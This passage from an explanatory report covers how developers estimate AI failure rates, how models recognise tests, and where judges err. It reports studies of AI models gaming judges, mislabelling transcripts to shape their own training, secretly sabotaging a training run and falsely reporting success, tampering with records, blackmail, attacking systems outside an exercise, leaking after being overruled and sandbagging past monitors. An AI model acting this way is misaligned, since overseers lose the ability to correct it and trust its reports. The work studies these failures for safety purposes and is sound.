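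The size of the gap between the proxy score and the trusted score is a poor signal, because one judge may be stricter than the other. Yang and colleagues instead check whether the trusted score falls while the proxy score rises, which a constant difference in strictness can't cause. Penalizing a model for moving away from the original is a common precaution, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't indicate when to stop, so it can't replace this check.

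The trusted judge cost Yang and colleagues about 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They give the model the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. But they trained only one model per setting, and the method can't detect a flaw in the rubric itself.

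*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead looks for exploitation in the answers a model writes during training, and tests this method by planting known biases in the judge. In a similar experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, models began exploiting six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A single check early in training could therefore miss exploitation that starts later.

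When failures are rare, using expert labels to decide when to stop training takes many hours of expert time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%, experts would have to read about 3,800 random outputs from each of the two versions, which is 950 hours per version at 15 minutes per output. Auditing a larger share of the outputs the judge flags would reduce those hours if the judge still caught most failures, but training may have taught the model to avoid being flagged. For frequent checks during training, a developer will usually have to rely on a stronger judge and reserve expert audits for versions it might release.

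## Models that recognise tests, and evaluators that are not independent

Experts auditing a model that a developer might release usually examine its behaviour in tests. If the model behaves better in tests than with real users, the measured failure rate will be too low even if the experts label every output correctly. The usual reason is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is in a test. Wealth maps don't have this problem. A map also has no stake in how rich a village appears, whereas the judge that scores a model is often a closely related model with similar blind spots and trained values.

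### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Statements are the easiest of these to count because many models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer, and a second model can search it for remarks such as "This appears to be a test."

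Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. But Forkast reports earlier Apollo figures of 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate depends heavily on the version and the tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate in its tests of leading models. The rate also depends on which remarks are counted. *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and scores confident ones higher.

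These figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. A model may therefore state suspicion less often without recognising fewer tests.

Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They measured how often a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guesses would score 0.5. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

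Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. They wrote 20 versions of the question and chose up to five for each model, because the same question could work well with one model and poorly with another. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Some of the cues the models picked up on were unrelated to testing. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use, and among real transcripts, the model that had written them accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly.

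Researchers with access to a model's internals can check whether it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network, with weights chosen to separate test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained such probes on six models, and all scored above 0.7 on the scale used for the transcript tests.

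Anthropic applies related methods to its automated audits. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model's internals showed signs that it was considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a figure of 43% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These later figures use a stricter definition, counting only transcripts in which a judge model connected the recognition of a test to a concrete choice. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

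### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise every test and still behave as it always does. To find out whether recognition affects its behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition and see if the behaviour changes.

The simplest way to check whether knowing about a test changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without that line and 7% with it. The rate for Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative because it comes from one task and a few days' work. Models may also react differently when they suspect a test themselves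 than when they are told about it.

Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 0% to about 7%. The reassuring 0% in the ordinary test therefore depended on the model recognising the test, unless the suppression also disturbed something else in the network.

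Changing what the model writes about a test has had less consistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding such remarks to the reasoning, or removing them, changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites a study of openly available models in which such changes had at most small effects on the models' answers. The two studies used different models, and the written remark may not be what drives the behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A developer therefore can't use a model's awareness score to work out how inaccurate its safety score is.

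Recognising a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which it could reach systems outside the exercise. Astra attacked such systems in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that none of the systems are real, these results overstate the danger, but the institute doesn't yet know whether this is so.

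### An error that cancels from the calibration sample

Suppose an expert could see what the model would have done in the same situation in real use. Let *D* be the verdict on that behaviour, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The expert's actual verdict, *H*, is about the test output, and *G* is the judge's:

*H* = *D* + *b*

*G* = *D* + *b* + *e*

Here *e* is the judge's error and *b* is the effect of the test. When the model would have been unsafe in real use but behaves well in the test, *b* is −1. In the calibration sample, the developer compares the two verdicts:

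*G* − *H* = *e*

The effect of the test has cancelled out. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the average of *e* from the average of *G*, which leaves the average of *D* plus the average of *b*. More audits make the estimate of that sum more precise but can't separate the two averages.

In the running example, suppose the model recognised half of the 10,000 test situations as tests and behaved safely in that half. The 200 unsafe outputs then all come from the other 5,000, a failure rate of 4%. The model would also fail 4% of the time with real users, where there is no test to recognise. The judge flags 6.7% of the test outputs, and the audit shows that this is 4.7 points too high, so the corrected rate is 2%. Experts who read all 10,000 outputs would also get 2%, as would a perfect judge.

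The true rate depends on how many tests the model recognised:

| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 2% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 2% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 2% | 20.0% |

The judge's scores and the experts' labels could be identical in all four rows. A held-out evaluator doesn't help either, because it scores the same outputs.

Excluding the transcripts in which the model mentions a test removes only part of the error. If the model mentions the test in half of the 5,000 cases where it recognises one, 7,500 transcripts remain, including all 200 unsafe ones. The estimate rises from 2% to 2.7%, still well below 4%. The remaining tests may also differ from real use in other ways, since the most dangerous situations are often those that look most like tests.

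The satellite could detect the extra pollution in American counties only because it also measured the air on unmonitored days. For an AI model, the equivalent evidence has to come from real use or from changing whether the model recognises tests.

Some outside evaluators have limited their conclusions because the model seemed to recognise tests. Apollo said that, given Astra's high awareness of being tested and the three days available for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

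### Shared errors and self-preference

Experts can find a judge's own mistakes, provided that they don't make the same ones. But developers often try to save on experts by adding another judge, and that works only if the judges make different mistakes. If two judges each miss a share *m* of unsafe outputs and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

share missed by both = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

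Two judges that each have a sensitivity of 90% would miss the same 1% of unsafe outputs if their errors were independent, or 2 of the 200 in the running example. They would miss the same 11 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, and the same 20 if the correlation were 1. The mistakes of the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* overlapped heavily.

A judge can also share blind spots with the model it scores. If a model writes code with a security flaw because it can't recognise that kind of flaw, a judge from the same family may miss it too. Suppose the judge in the running example catches 90% of unsafe outputs from other developers' models but only 70% from its own family. If a model in its family fails 2% of the time, the judge flags 6.3% of its outputs, which the old error rates convert to an estimated failure rate of 1.5%. The model then appears to fail about a quarter less often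 than a competitor with the same true failure rate. This error is part of *e*, so an expert audit would reveal it, but only if the audit included that model's outputs.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour itself or related models. Anthropic tests for it by checking whether a Claude model rates a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b* of the third-party summary reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while the effect for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in between.

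Even 0.2 points can matter when a cut-off determines what counts as a failure. For example, one transcript in five might score one point lower. If the cut-off is seven and 2% of all transcripts would otherwise score exactly seven, the reported failure rate falls by 0.4 percentage points. The test also covers only favouritism that depends on the judge being told who the author is. A judge might still prefer answers that resemble its own without knowing who wrote them.

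Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure a related bias, by asking models to choose between options, one of which benefited the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it reasoned for longer. This was because it more often recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it spread its choices more evenly. Developers can deal with a missing verdict more easily than a biased one.

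### Judges that changed labels because of their use

An experiment by Lynch and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that a judge's values can distort its verdicts. They took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction to help with either political surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI models. They then asked judges whether the model had followed the instruction. The right answer was always no, however good the reasons for refusing.

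The researchers told the judges that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would serve as negative examples in training, so the correct label would teach future models not to refuse. Five Claude judges then gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls, compared with 1% to 14% for four judges from other companies. Each figure comes from 90 calls.

The researchers then varied the instructions while keeping the transcripts the same:

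| Instructions to the judge | Wrong labels, Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label trains refusals away | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| The wrong label trains refusals away | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| The correct label trains refusals away, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| The correct label trains refusals away, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

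The drop in the second row shows that the stated use of the label influenced the verdict. Some judges also acknowledged in their reasoning that the model had refused, then argued for the wrong label because of its effect on training. With the stricter definition, Mythos Preview returned no valid label in 76% of calls, mostly because it refused to give one. When given the option to decline, the Claude judges mostly took it, and none gave the correct label. Declining is still far better than a wrong label, because the developer can see that a verdict is missing and send the transcript to an expert.

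Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important and searched less hard for matters that would sway other judges, so the gap between companies is not a ranking of reliability. OpenAI models also entered false labels during Apollo's simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Astra entered none in 20,000 runs whose instructions explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare.

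The same problem appeared in Petri's auditor, which conducts the conversations in Anthropic's automated audits rather than judging finished transcripts. It doesn't normally give such labels, so Lynch and colleagues asked it to add one at the end of each audit. When the correct label would lead to training that removed refusals, auditors running on Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in 10 of 10 runs, those on Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, and those on GPT-5.4 in none. When the researchers reversed the consequence, the auditors gave no wrong labels in 30 runs. One Opus 4.6 auditor accurately described a refusal in its report but then labelled the model compliant.

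A judge's error rate can therefore depend on what the developer says the labels are for. Mythos Preview mislabelled 85.6% of calls when the instructions mentioned a consequence, but 27.8% when they didn't. A validation study with neutral instructions would have greatly underestimated the error rate. A developer can instead have the judge score all outputs for their real purpose, then draw a random sample for the experts, so that the judge can't treat the audited outputs differently from the rest.

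### Interference before the evaluation

In the same study, some models interfered with work that an evaluation depends on. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent for an AI company had objected to a training run meant to remove another model's capacity for introspection. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes interfered openly. In one of the secret cases, Gemini reported that the run had succeeded and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Without that admission, the team would have believed that the resulting model had received the intended training.

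Evaluation awareness doesn't clearly explain Gemini's behaviour. Gemini mentioned a possible test in 12 of the 20 runs and secretly interfered in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, the difference is too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour, and Gemini may have suspected one in the other 8 runs without mentioning it.

In another scenario, a company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Claude Opus 4.5 coached a hesitant employee on how to raise the matter with outside researchers after management had rejected the model's concerns. The models rarely leaked confidential information themselves. Opus 4.7 did so in 3 of 20 runs, and no other model did so more than once. In the remaining scenario, which was about fraud, a founder hid from investors a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, while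 Sonnet 4.6 never did.

All of these events took place in simulated scenarios that the researchers had refined until they produced striking failures. The frequencies show that the behaviour recurs under those conditions, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is in ordinary work. They also depend on how a single judge, GPT-5.5, categorised the transcripts, and the published error bars don't include its mistakes.

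### Tests based on real use

Making a test resemble real use can reduce its effect on a model's behaviour. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra continue each one from the same point. Another model simulated the software's responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's, 53% fewer.

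The simulation was realistic but not perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol compared Astra's simulated continuations with the originals and picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, the reduction was 57%. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but suspicion that didn't appear in the reasoning still could.

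The difference between 73 and 34 flags is too large to be chance, but the flags are not expert verdicts. A false alarm rate of 0.06% would produce all 34 of Astra's flags. Experts could read every flagged task in a day or two, but they would also need to read a sample of the unflagged tasks to estimate how much the monitor missed.

A developer can avoid simulation by auditing outputs from real use. The model then has no test to recognise, though it may occasionally mistake a real task for one. But these audits can begin only once people are using the model, so companies usually start with their own staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety controls, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At a rate of 0.01%, a random audit of 500 outputs would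 have only about a one in 20 chance of including a case. Developers therefore need a cheap monitor to find most cases, and random expert audits to check the monitor.

Comparing failure rates in tests and real use would reveal a large effect. If the rate is 2% in tests and 4% in real use, experts would need to label about 1,100 random outputs from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Part of that difference could arise because users ask for different things than testers do. OpenAI's approach avoids this problem because both models continue the same real tasks.

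### Judges from other families and models with planted flaws

Using a judge from another company reduces the risk that judge and model share values or blind spots. In the labelling experiment, it would have prevented most of the errors. But Apollo's results show that models from another company can falsify labels too, and judges from different developers can make the same mistakes. A developer can measure how often their mistakes overlap on expert-labelled outputs, then add the judge that catches the most errors that the first one misses. Outputs on which the judges disagree are also good candidates for an audit, as long as the others have some chance of being selected. All the judges still assess only the model's behaviour in the test.

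Researchers can test a whole audit, not just the judge, on a model with a flaw they planted. In a *hidden-objective auditing game*, one team trains a model to pursue a secret goal, and other teams try to discover it. This helps because the organisers know the right answer, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

Bloom's comparison of altered and unaltered models was easier than a real auditing game, because the researchers told the tool which oddity to look for. An auditor in a real game has to consider everything that could be wrong, so a high score on Bloom's test doesn't show that an audit would find an unknown flaw.

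Other planted flaws are closer to the problem of evaluation awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew the hidden behaviour, so they could confirm that the method recovered it. This supports using the method on models whose behaviour outside tests is unknown, as in the blackmail experiment, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack.

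Planted flaws may differ from natural ones. For example, a model trained to react to one particular signal may be easier to expose than one whose behaviour developed over long and varied training. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* partly addresses this concern. It describes a model trained to mark its answers when it recognised a test but not to mention the test in its reasoning. The model recognised tests from ordinary cues in the prompt rather than a planted signal, and did so about as well as before this training. Its recognition is therefore fairly natural, but the researchers still chose how it would respond when it recognised a test.

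Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones, since an ordinary model may never try to hide anything. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform deliberately without getting caught, Astra could do so undetected by monitors built to catch this, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. A clean report from those monitors therefore doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance. If an audit fails to find a planted flaw, that is strong evidence that it can miss flaws of that kind, but finding one is weaker evidence that it would catch flaws nobody thought to plant.
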